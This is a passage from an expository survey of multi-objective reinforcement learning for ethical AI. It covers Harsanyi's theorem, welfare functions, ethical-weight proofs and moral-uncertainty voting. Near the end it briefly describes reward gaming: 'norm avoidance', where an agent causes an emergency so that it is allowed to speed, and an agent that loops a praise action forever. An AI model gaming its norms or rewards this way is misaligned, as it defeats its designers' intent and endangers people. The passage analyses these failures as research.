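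One reply to Sen adds a premise, Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one lottery is better for a person than another exactly when it offers more expected welfare. Utility is then a linear function of welfare, and the sum is utilitarian. But the hypothesis also implies that a bet with even chances of doubling a person's welfare or wiping it out is just as good for them as keeping what they have, which is hard to believe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves replies instead that "amount of welfare" had no exact meaning before Harsanyi. If one box is "twice the size" of another, this could refer to its height, its face area or its volume, and people may choose the most useful measure. Greaves thinks they may likewise choose to measure welfare by utility. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) start from a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk. They argue that if this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a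 way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, the theorem's sum is a weighted version of the utilitarian one.

Sen had also complained that the weights change with the utility functions used in the theorem. Mongin (1994) proved a version that covers many sets of utility functions at once, and argued that this settles at least one of Sen's major objections.

Sen was right that Harsanyi's theorem does not by itself establish utilitarianism, but it does show that an impartial observer's attitude to inequality between people must match the attitude to risk that is right for a single person. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's premises and thinks it unwise to gamble with one person's welfare cannot consistently be indifferent to how a fixed total of welfare is shared out.

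### The convex hull

Whether or not a weighted sum is the right goal, some outcomes are beyond its reach. Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies:

| Policy | Ann's return | Ben's return |
|---|---|---|
| Favour Ann | 10 | 0 |
| Favour Ben | 0 | 10 |
| Share | 4 | 4 |

None of these policies dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. Sharing also gives the worse-off person more than either other policy does. But if Ann's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two numbers is always 5 or more, so no choice of weights makes the agent share.

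The reason is geometric. Each policy is a point on a graph, with Ann's return on one axis and Ben's on the other. The convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and a higher sum moves the line outwards. The last policy the line touches has the highest score, and it is always on the outer edge of the hull. The line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) passes through (5, 5), so sharing at (4, 4) lies behind it. If sharing gave 6 each, the agent would choose it for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

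Deschamps and colleagues give the same kind of example for a self-driving car that trades speed against comfort, with one undominated policy that no choice of weights selects. Designers often train an agent many times with different weights and plot the results to see what compromises are available. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) point out in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* that such a sweep can find only points on the hull. A designer could easily conclude from it, wrongly, that no policy like sharing exists.

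*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning that rules out most ways of making the agent share with a single reward, even one that is not a weighted sum of the original two. The theorem implies that a scalar Markovian reward, which is a single number that depends only on the present step, cannot express maximin or three other common rules for combining objectives, except in trivial cases. In one trivial case, Ben's return is lower than Ann's under every policy, so the designer can just reward Ben's return.

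### Averaging first or scoring first

Now let the agent toss a coin at the start of each episode and then either favour Ann or favour Ben throughout. The expected returns are (5, 5). Whether this is better than sharing depends on when the designer applies the scalarisation function. If u is that function, G is the vector of returns from one episode and E marks an average over episodes, the two criteria are:

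- scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[G])
- expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(G)]

For a weighted sum they are equal. With maximin, where u is the lower of the two returns, they differ:

| Policy | Expected returns | Minimum under SER | Minimum under ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour Ann | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Favour Ben | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Share | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

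The agent tosses the coin under SER, but it shares under ESR because one person gets nothing in every episode with a coin toss. If SER policies can include coin tosses, sharing is no longer on the Pareto front, since the toss's expected return of (5, 5) is better for both people than the (4, 4) from sharing.

Economists have argued over the same choice since the 1960s. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, disputed Harsanyi's premise that the observer obeys expected utility theory. In Diamond's example, a society can either give a benefit to one person for certain or toss a coin between two people. If it is equally good for either person to have the benefit, Harsanyi's observer must be indifferent between these procedures. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. *Quadratic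 Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) gives a legal example of this view, the trial of a sailor who helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, replied that societies should meet the same standards of rationality as individuals. Sen answered that this begs the question, because the dispute is about what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that nature has already held a lottery by giving people their genes and circumstances at random, so an official lottery adds nothing. Epstein and Segal accept that a second lottery may be pointless where nature has already held a fair one, but they don't think this shows that fair chances are worthless.

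With a non-linear function, SER rewards fair chances and ESR rewards fair outcomes, and each violates one of Harsanyi's premises. An SER agent violates expected utility theory when it prefers the coin toss to both of the policies it mixes, because under that theory the score of a mixture is the average of the two policies' scores, which cannot be higher than both. An ESR agent violates the Pareto principle when it chooses sharing over the coin toss, because Ann and Ben each expect 4 from sharing and 5 from the coin toss.

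The better criterion depends on what an episode represents. If Ann and Ben meet the agent every day for a year, coin tosses will give each of them close to 5 a day on average, and neither will have much to complain about. If an episode happens only once, as in a rescue, the loser is never compensated. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery firm that serves only one of its two large clients in each period. The deliveries are fair on average, but a neglected client may cancel its contract before they even out. Singh and colleagues, who trained agents under ESR in a survival game, make the ethical version of this argument, that good conduct in one episode does not help a creature harmed in another.

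### Other welfare functions

Designers who reject the weighted sum have several alternatives. Write x₁, …, xₙ for the returns to n people, or on n objectives.

- Maximin: W = min(x₁, …, xₙ). Only the worst-off person counts.
- Nash product: W = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ, for positive returns. Doubling one person's return is worth as much as doubling anyone else's. Changing the unit on Ann's scale multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, so the product needs a meaningful zero for each person but no common unit.
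- Generalised Gini: sort the returns from lowest to highest and take a weighted sum in which lower returns get larger weights. Mongin and Pivato give W = (3x₁ + x₂)/4 for two people, where x₁ is the lower return.
- Soft maximin: W = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ), where f curves so that losses count for more than gains. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, tested several curves. In their preferred version, with its scaling constant set to 1, f(x) = ln(x + 1) for positive x and f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise. A gain of 3 then adds about 1.4, and a loss of 3 subtracts about 19.

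All four prefer sharing at (4, 4) to favouring Ann at (10, 0). They disagree about a policy that gives Ann 9 and Ben 2:

| Function | Share (4, 4) | Ann 9, Ben 2 | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 11 | Ann 9, Ben 2 |
| Maximin | 4 | 2 | Share |
| Nash product | 16 | 18 | Ann 9, Ben 2 |
| Gini | 4 | 3.75 | Share |
| Soft maximin | 3.22 | 3.40 | Ann 9, Ben 2 |

*Projection Optimization* (2025) puts much of this range under the control of a single number, for use in training language models on several objectives at once. The score is a weighted p-norm:

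W = (α₁x₁ᵖ + … + αₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The weights α add up to 1, and p sets the degree of fairness. With p = 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum. If the weights are equal, favouring Ann then scores 5 and sharing scores 4. With p = ½ and the same weights, favouring Ann scores only 2.5, while sharing still scores 4. As p approaches 0, the ranking approaches that of the Nash product, and as p goes to minus infinity, it approaches maximin. The mathematics gives no basis for choosing either p or the weights.

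### Why the agent has to remember

An agent that maximises a weighted sum can ignore past rewards, since one more unit for Ann adds the same amount however much she already has. With the other functions, the value of a unit depends on what each person has received so far. Under maximin, if Ann has 6 and Ben has 2, another unit for Ann adds nothing, because Ben still has the minimum of 2.

Deschamps and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery truck that serves clients A and B, where the truck's score is the smaller of the two clients' delivery totals. If the truck always does the same thing in the same state, it always picks the same client and scores 0. If it can remember past deliveries, it can alternate, and after ten deliveries each client has 5. A truck without a memory could toss a coin before each delivery. Its expected totals are also 5 and 5, so it does just as well under SER.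 Under ESR it scores only about 3.8 on average, because one client usually gets more of the ten deliveries than the other.

Singh and colleagues use a standard way to give an agent the memory it needs. They add the rewards collected so far to what the agent observes at each step. They then pay it the change in its score:

reward at step t = u(total after step t) − u(total before step t)

These rewards add up exactly to u(G) for the whole episode, as long as u starts at 0 and the designer does not discount. If the truck delivers to A, then A again, then B, its totals are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1), and its rewards are 0, 0 and 1. An ordinary single-objective algorithm can use these rewards to learn to maximise ESR.

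The designer can apply the curve to each step's reward or, as Smith and colleagues did, to an estimate of the whole return. Applying it to each step's reward makes the agent more cautious, because a good step can no longer offset a bad one before the penalty applies, but it also slows learning.

Agents that care about fair chances need memory too. Critics of Diamond point out that after the coin has landed for Ann, the observer seems to have the same reason as before to toss it again, and so on for ever. Epstein and Segal answer that Ben has had his chance, so the claims are no longer equal. In their example, two people toss a coin for a benefit worth 10 to the winner. The observer also has two units of money to give out, and receiving none, one or both is worth 0, 2 or 3 to a person. The observer maximises the product of the two expected utilities, and the best plan is to toss the coin and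 give each person one unit of money. But if the observer recalculates after person 1 has won, splitting the money gives 12 × 2 = 24, while giving it all to the loser gives 10 × 3 = 30, so the observer breaks the plan. To keep to it, the observer has to switch to a new function, u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, which takes account of the chance that person 2 had and lost. Splitting the money then scores 172 and giving it all to the loser scores 156, so the observer splits it as planned.

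### Is a single reward enough?

Silver and colleagues proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that a single reward suffices for intelligence. They considered such a reward expressive enough because it can represent weighted combinations of goals, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues objected in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that weighted combinations leave out many reasonable compromises. They added that an agent that keeps its objectives separate can adapt quickly when priorities change, while a single-reward agent has to learn again. They also thought that maximising a single number carries an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

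A commenter on an Alignment Forum post by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert objected that an agent that computes a vector V and then maximises some function S(V) still has a single objective, S(V).

A single reward that depends only on the present step cannot express maximin, so Vamplew and colleagues are right about that case. If the reward can also depend on what the agent has already collected, it can express any ESR objective, by the method that Singh and colleagues use. Silver and colleagues allowed for such a reward, because their definition lets both the agent and its environment depend on the whole history. But no single reward can express SER with maximin, even if it depends on the past, because an agent with that objective sometimes strictly prefers a coin toss between two policies to either policy alone, and an agent that maximises an expected total never does.

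The commenter still saw two practical reasons to keep the vector: a person can inspect it and can change S while the agent is running. Neither reason depends on a theorem about what a single reward can express, and both may matter more to many designers than such theorems do.

### Objectives with different time preferences

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) starts from Harsanyi's theorem and lets each objective have its own discount factor. It proves that no reward based only on the present step can then combine the objectives consistently, so even a weighted sum may have to depend on earlier steps.

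Suppose Ann and Ben have equal weights, but Ann is patient, with a discount factor of 0.9, and Ben is impatient, with a factor of 0.5. At step 5, the agent can give either 1 unit to Ann or 2 to Ben. At the start, Ann's unit is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and Ben's two are worth 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.06, so the agent plans to help Ann. If it reapplies the equal weights at step 5, it compares 1 with 2 and helps Ben instead, even though only the time has changed.

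To keep to its plan, the agent has to multiply each person's weight by their discount factor at every step, so by step 5 Ben's weight is about a twentieth of Ann's. Pitis's scheme does this by storing one extra number for each objective. As a result, impatient people steadily lose influence over the agent. Ben might reasonably complain at step 5 that he cares about the present as much as Ann does. Resetting the weights at each step would treat him better, but the agent could no longer keep to its plans.

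### Impossibility theorems in population ethics

Harsanyi's theorem applies to a fixed group of people. When an agent's choices affect who will exist, combining welfare becomes much harder. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2018) draws on proofs by philosophers, notably Gustaf Arrhenius, that no ranking of populations satisfies all of a short list of conditions that almost everyone finds compelling.

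A puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates how these proofs work. Suppose ten people have 10 units of welfare each. Adding ten more people with 2 units each seems not to make things worse, since their lives are worth living and nobody else loses. Replacing that population with twenty people who all have 7 units seems an improvement, because both total welfare and equality rise. Repeating these steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which we must judge at least as good as the original. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. A designer who maximises total welfare has to accept it. Maximising average welfare avoids it, but implies that adding happy people makes things worse whenever they are even slightly less happy than the rest.

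Eckersley concluded that systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. He suggested leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked, or spreading probability over several complete rankings, and proved lower bounds on how much uncertainty the impossibility theorems then require. Such bounds arise when judgments form a cycle. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, every complete ranking must reject at least one of these judgments, so at least one of them has a one in three or greater chance of being rejected, however the designer spreads the probability.

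Eckersley's proposal makes the conflict explicit but doesn't resolve it. An agent that is unsure how to rank two populations still has to act, and if its designer tells it to maximise the average over the possible rankings, it has an objective function again. The proposal works best where the agent can leave the choice to people, who face the same impossibility theorems but can argue about which condition to give up.

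## Proofs of ethical learning in designed environments

A weighted sum cannot select every policy on the Pareto front. But if the weight on ethics is large enough, it can always select a policy that does as well as possible on an ethical objective and, among such policies, does best at the agent's own task. Researchers in Barcelona use this fact to calculate how large the weight must be, and they prove that an agent that learns an optimal policy with that weight will behave ethically by the designer's definition.

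Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, observed that designers often added an ethical reward to an agent's ordinary reward, but knew of nobody who had guaranteed that the agent would learn to behave ethically. For example, a robot sent to buy something will steal it if the penalty for theft is too small. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, compares this use of rewards to mechanism design, in which a designer sets the rules so that self-interested agents produce a good outcome. The designer changes the rewards in the agent's environment, not its learning algorithm, so that behaving ethically is in the agent's own interest.

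### From a moral value to a reward

The designer starts from a moral value, such as civility. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) defines a moral value as a set of norms plus an evaluation function. Each norm prohibits, permits or obliges an action. The evaluation function scores actions from −1, strongly against the value, to 1, strongly for it. The definition includes this function to cover supererogatory acts, such as giving to charity, which a list of duties leaves out because they are good but go beyond duty.

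The agent then has three rewards:

- The individual reward measures success at its own task, with no ethical content.
- The normative reward is −1 for each norm that an action breaches, and 0 otherwise.
- The evaluative reward is the action's score if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.

I, N and P are a policy's expected returns on these three rewards (P for praise). A policy is ethical if it maximises both N and P. It is ethical-optimal if it also has the highest I among the ethical policies. For example, an ethical-optimal commuter puts litter in the bin and otherwise takes the quickest route to work.

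This definition makes supererogation a duty, so an agent that follows every norm still counts as unethical if it could have earned more praise. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that the definition can seem too restrictive, but defend it as necessary for proving guarantees, much as game theorists assume that rational agents always maximise their utility.

### The theorem

The designer combines the rewards into one, a step called ethical embedding, so that the agent maximises

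I + w(N + P)

where w is the ethical weight. The theorem has two assumptions: the environment has finitely many states and actions, and at least one ethical policy exists. Philosophers know the second as "ought implies can". Under these assumptions, there is a weight w for which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal.

Since some policy achieves the highest N and the highest P together, any policy with the highest N + P must achieve both, and every unethical policy falls short of that total. If an unethical policy falls short by d but gets g more individual reward than the ethical-optimal policy, it scores lower overall once wd is greater than g, so w has to exceed g/d. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these ratios is the largest, and any w above it makes every unethical policy score lower than the ethical-optimal one. The remaining policies all have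 the same N + P, so the individual reward determines which is optimal.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues split the ethical reward in two so that an agent could not accumulate praise while ignoring norms. But they then add the two parts with equal weight, so an agent would breach a norm if doing so earned two units of praise and incurred a penalty of one. The assumption that an ethical policy exists excludes such cases, so it matters more than it might seem to.

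Checking every policy is impractical, because an environment with only ten states and four actions has over a million deterministic policies. The algorithm instead computes the policies on the convex hull, sorts them by N + P, and compares only the top two. Two are enough because, as w rises, more ethical policies on the hull replace less ethical ones as the highest in weighted value, so the second-ranked policy is the last one that the ethical-optimal policy must outperform.

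### The Public Civility Game

In the example that accompanies the proof, two agents walk side by side to their destinations, and a piece of garbage blocks the left agent's path. The left agent can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but may hit the other agent, or push it into a wastebasket. Only the left agent learns. The right one walks straight ahead, except that it has a 50% chance of standing still at the first step.

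The left agent receives 20 for reaching its goal and −1 for every other step. In the 2021 version, hitting the other agent costs 10 and putting the garbage in a wastebasket earns 10. With a discount factor of 0.7, the hull contains three policies:

| Policy | Individual return (I) | Norms (N) | Praise (P) | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −5 | 0 | below 0.52 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0 | 1.2 | between 0.52 and 0.7 |
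| Ethical | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

An individual return of 4.67 corresponds to reaching the goal on the fourth step, and 0.59 to reaching it on the sixth, so acting civilly delays the agent by two steps. The Regimented policy never hits anyone but receives only half of the available praise.

To find the weight, the designer compares the Ethical and Regimented policies. The Ethical policy wins when

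0.59 + 2.4w > 1.43 + 1.2w

which simplifies to w > 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set w to 0.71 and trained the agent with Q-learning. It settled on the Ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. In the 2022 version of the game, the ethical rewards are ten times smaller, and the smallest sufficient weight is 7 instead of 0.7. The behaviour is the same, so the weight by itself does not measure how much the agent "cares" about civility.

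They looked for the smallest weight because they wanted to change the original environment as little as possible. As a result, at w = 0.71 the Ethical policy scores only about half a percent higher than the Regimented policy (2.294 against 2.282). The theorem covers only optimal policies, and an agent that learns approximately, as most agents with neural networks do, could easily end up with the Regimented one. At w = 10 the scores would be 24.6 and 13.4, so the larger weight looks like the better choice for any learner that may fall short of the optimum.

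The weight also depends on how much the agent discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.5, the delayed praise is worth less, and by the same arithmetic the Ethical policy needs a weight of more than 1.1. At a weight of 0.71, the agent would return to the Regimented policy.

### Surveys and apples

Rodríguez Soto's thesis applies the method to a conversational agent that conducts surveys. The agent's individual objective is to collect as much information as possible, and its moral value is respect. In the redesigned environment, the agent learned to ask its questions respectfully while still seeking information.

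When several agents learn at once, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so a proof about a single learner is not enough. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (2023), Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar identified a family of games in which a designer can guarantee that the agents learn ethical behaviour together. Their example is an ethical version of the Gathering Game, in which agents collect apples. Some agents gather more easily than others, and those with apples to spare can put them in a donation box. When the agents were rewarded for beneficence, they learned to compensate for the inequality between them.

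### Ranking several values

Most people hold more than one moral value, and these values can conflict. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) therefore ranks them in lexicographic order. It counts the agent's own task as the value of "achievement", which can take any place except first, on the principle that the end does not justify the means. An ethical policy is now one that comes first under this ranking.

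They prove that in any finite environment, some set of positive weights makes the best policy under the ranking optimal for a weighted sum of the values. The proof starts with the two lowest values, where a large enough weight on the higher one is sufficient, as before. The designer can then treat the weighted pair as a single objective, add the next higher value with its own weight, and continue. A best policy under a ranking always exists in a finite environment, so the designer no longer has to assume that one policy can satisfy every moral demand at once. However, "ethical" now means only "best under this ranking", and such a policy may do badly on every value below the top one.

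To find actual weights, the algorithm computes the hull, picks the best policy under the ranking, and solves a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The weights must all be positive, with the weight on achievement fixed at 1, and must make the chosen policy score higher than every other policy on the hull. Among the weights that meet these conditions, the programme finds those that minimise the chosen policy's total score, because the researchers assume that incentives cost the designer something.

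They tested this on a simulated car that drives across a small grid while pedestrians choose their crossings partly at random. On achievement, the car earns 14 for arriving and loses 1 for every other step. It loses 10 on safety if it runs into a pedestrian and 10 on comfort if it drives over a bumpy area. Safety ranks first, then comfort, then achievement.

| | Achievement | Comfort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
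| Returns of the ethical policy | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns when only achievement counts | 10 | −20 | −7.5 |
| Weights found | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

A car trained with Q-learning on these weights learned the ethical policy and reached its destination without hitting a pedestrian or a bump. Safety has the smaller weight even though it ranks above comfort. This is possible because the ethical policy scores 0 on both values, so its total is 6 whatever their weights are, and any pair of weights sufficient to make that policy optimal satisfies the linear programme equally well. Someone who inspected these weights could therefore wrongly conclude that the designer cared more about bumps than about pedestrians.

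Safety and comfort also never conflict in the experiment. One policy is perfect on both, so swapping them in the ranking would change nothing. In the later journal version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) report that the car's behaviour does differ with the order of the values. In the 2023 environment, only moving achievement up the ranking could have changed the car's behaviour.

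Computing time is a serious limit. The 2023 paper measured it in WalkRoom, an artificial grid world with one dimension per value. These are the average times for a grid seven cells wide:

| Values | States | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each added value also multiplies the number of states by seven, so the table overstates the effect of the values alone. Of the 64 combinations of grid size and number of values, 13 took more than ten hours. Computing the hull takes almost all of the time. After that, choosing a policy and finding its weights takes about a hundredth of a second, so a designer who changes the ranking can get new weights almost at once.

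### Objections to the ranking

Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this system, with its separate rewards, to the other two they examine, but object that a fixed ranking gives each value the same relative importance in every situation. A person should save a drowning child even if it means breaking a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but a child's welfare does not always outweigh a promise, for instance when the child only wants an ice cream. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) similarly objects that fixing priorities at design time assumes ethical expectations are stable, foreseeable and much the same for everyone.

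Because rewards depend on the state, the designer could give no reward for trivial gains in welfare, and the promise would then take priority over the ice cream. But the designer would have to write such exceptions by hand, and the ranking was supposed to settle these conflicts. Being able to re-rank objectives easily helps when a society changes its priorities, but not when two situations in the same episode call for different priorities.

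A strict ranking also has a problem with risk. The simulated car has a route with no chance of a collision, but every journey on a real road carries some risk, and the only perfectly safe policy is to stay parked. If safety ranks first, the theorem still guarantees that suitable weights exist, but they will keep the car parked however small the danger.

Knoks and Slavkovik also object that achievement, meaning the agent's success at its own task, is a matter of self-interest rather than a moral value. If achievement ranks last, the agent picks the most effective of the moral policies, which is not a problem. If it ranks above a moral value, training will sometimes teach the agent to act immorally by sacrificing that value to its own goal.

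Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues took achievement from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values. This is a weak defence, since the list also includes power and hedonism and describes what people want as much as what they morally ought to do. A better defence is that an agent's task often serves someone else. An ambulance should drive over a bump to reach a patient sooner, so achievement ought to outrank comfort there. But the patient's life is the reason to drive over the bump, and the designer could rank that separately. Knoks and Slavkovik seem to be right on this point, and designers can easily fix the problem by ranking achievement last, as the car experiment and the single-value version already do.

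### Neither utilitarian nor deontological

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues regard virtue ethics, consequentialism and duty ethics as complementary. They wanted a definition of moral value compatible with all three, and their scheme does not belong to any of them.

It resembles deontology in that norms apply to the agent's own actions and success at the task is not supposed to excuse a breach, but the agent treats a norm only as a penalty to weigh against other rewards. In the car experiment, running into a pedestrian subtracts 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 from the reward, and each step saved adds 1. On this map, no policy gains reward overall from a collision. If a road closure meant that hitting someone would save six steps, a car that kept learning with the same weights would hit them. Where breaches are unavoidable, under the 2021 definition the agent also prefers one breach now to two a moment later,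 and a late breach to an early one, because it discounts penalties like any other reward. Many deontologists would reject weighing breaches in this way.

The scheme is not utilitarian either, because the ethical reward in the Public Civility Game does not measure anyone's welfare. The penalty for hitting the other agent is the same whether it causes a bruise or a broken leg, and the learner's delay has no ethical weight. A utilitarian would count both the severity of the injury and the delay. A designer could still use the ranked version to build a utilitarian agent, by making total welfare the highest value and leaving the agent's task to break ties. The theorem would still hold, because it does not depend on what the ethical reward measures.

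### What the designer has to get right

The guarantee therefore applies only after someone has expressed moral values as numbers. Researchers can try to learn the values from people instead, as in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but the theorem would then guarantee alignment with the learned values, including any errors in them.

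The single-value version also leaves out moral dilemmas. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that a true dilemma has good arguments on every side, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. But the theorem can be inapplicable even without a true dilemma. Suppose an agent is forbidden to walk on the grass but can reach an injured person only by crossing it. Most people would find the choice easy. But no policy both obeys the norm and earns the most praise, so no policy is ethical by the definition and the proof does not apply.

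Norms with exceptions would solve this case. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) develops a system that uses them, in which a separate reasoning component weighs the arguments of different stakeholders and decides whether a norm applies in the current context. Alcaraz also warns of "norm avoidance", a problem related to reward hacking in which the agent exploits its norms. For example, if a rule against speeding has an exception for emergencies, an agent could learn to cause an emergency so that it is allowed to speed.

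Rewarding praiseworthy actions can cause a similar problem. If the civil commuter could take the garbage out of the wastebasket and put it back, it would earn the praise reward each time. With a large enough ethical weight, it would repeat this forever and never get to work, and this policy would be ethical-optimal under the designer's definition.

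## Simulated trolley problems: agents uncertain which moral theory is right

The proofs about ethical weights assume the designer has already decided what counts as ethical. Many designers have not, and moral philosophers have not agreed on a theory. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents to act on several moral theories at once, and used small simulated trolley problems to compare ways of settling conflicts between the theories.

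Each theory i has a credence, Cᵢ, and a choice-worthiness function, Wᵢ, which scores an action and its immediate outcome in each state, much as a reward function does. The credences add up to 1, and the designer sets them, perhaps from a survey of the people affected. Unlike the agent in Abel and colleagues' Cake or Death, this one cannot ask which act is ethical, and its credences stay fixed.

Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty mostly discuss single choices between whole outcomes. A reinforcement learning agent takes many small actions, so it also needs to know how each theory scores what comes later. For each theory, it estimates

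Qᵢ(s, a) = the expected discounted sum of Wᵢ after taking action a in state s

This sum assumes that the agent will follow its actual compromise policy afterwards, not the policy that theory i would recommend.

### Expected choice-worthiness and the problem of scale

The simplest compromise is a sum weighted by credence:

R = C₁W₁ + C₂W₂ + … + CₙWₙ

Philosophers call this maximising expected choice-worthiness. It treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts.

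A useful test is the double trolley problem, in which a trolley is heading for X people. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch that diverts the trolley towards two other people, or push a large man onto the track, which stops the trolley but harms him.

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

The utilitarian scores count everyone who is harmed. The deontological scores count only harm the agent causes, with a larger penalty for pushing someone than for diverting a trolley. With X = 10 and equal credences, pushing scores −2.5, switching −1.5 and doing nothing −5, so the agent flips the switch. If the designer multiplies the utilitarian scores by ten, pushing scores −7, switching −10.5 and doing nothing −50, so the agent pushes the man, even though the moral judgments behind the scores have not changed.

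Ecoffet and Lehman used the classic trolley problem to show that rescaling one theory's scores can change what the agent does. The agent can either do nothing or divert the trolley towards one person. Diverting it scores −1 under both utilitarianism and deontology. Doing nothing scores −X under utilitarianism, where X is the number of people on the main track, and 0 under deontology. With five people on the main track, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 20%. When they multiplied the deontological scores by ten, the threshold rose to about 71%.

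Comparing moral theories that have no common unit is difficult in the same way as comparing welfare between people. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarianism and deontology share a unit. When some theories share one, they suggest first combining those theories by expected choice-worthiness and using another method only for the theories that remain.

A common scale would not remove every objection. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, behind a closed door, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home.

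| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choice-worthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because a theory in which it has 1% credence contributes almost all of the total. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Szabo and colleagues prove that expected choice-worthiness is maximally vulnerable to it, and propose either discarding extreme scores or choosing the action with the highest credence-weighted median. The median rule is never fanatical by their definition. But with only two theories, the weighted median is the score given by whichever theory has more than half the credence, so the other theory has no influence, however much is at stake.

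Designers still set such scales by hand. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a reward function for self-driving cars with an optional ethical part. The utilitarian term decreases in proportion to the number of people injured, and the Kantian term subtracts 100 if the car deliberately drives through a pedestrian to reduce injuries elsewhere. This penalty is meant to exceed any positive reward the car could earn, so that the car never chooses to do this. But the car can also increase its total reward by avoiding other penalties. If each injury subtracts 1, preventing more than 100 injuries would outweigh the Kantian penalty.

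### Proportional say and Nash voting

Without a common scale, Ecoffet and Lehman propose a principle of proportional say, under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the size of its numbers. Their first method, Nash voting, gives each theory its own voter, a neural network that tries to maximise that theory's choice-worthiness over the episode. All voters start with equal budgets. At each step:

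1. Every voter casts votes for or against each available action, written Vᵢ(s, a), with negative numbers for votes against.
2. The agent multiplies the votes by the theories' credences and takes the action with the highest total, C₁V₁(s, a) + … + CₙVₙ(s, a).
3. Each voter pays for its votes out of its budget. The cost is the sum of their absolute sizes. If a voter tries to spend more than it has left, the program scales its votes down to fit.

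The voters train against each other. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which no voter could do better by changing only its own strategy.

Ecoffet and Lehman reject giving larger budgets to theories with more credence, because splitting a theory in two can then give it more votes in total. Suppose a vote uses up budget equal to the square of its size, and utilitarianism has a budget of 0.6 and deontology 0.4. Utilitarianism can cast √0.6, or about 0.77 votes, and deontology √0.4, or about 0.63. If a philosopher then distinguishes two kinds of deontology that agree about this case, each gets a budget of 0.2. Together they can cast 2√0.2, or about 0.89 votes, and win. With equal budgets and votes weighted by credence, the split makes no difference.

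### Variance voting

Nash voters can vote tactically. A voter whose theory barely prefers one action to another can still spend its whole budget on the first. Variance voting prevents this by calculating the votes directly from each theory's scores. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ(s) is theory i's average score across the actions available in state s. The denominator σᵢ measures the spread of the theory's scores. To compute it, the program takes the variance of the scores across actions in each state, averages it over the states the agent visits, and takes the square root.

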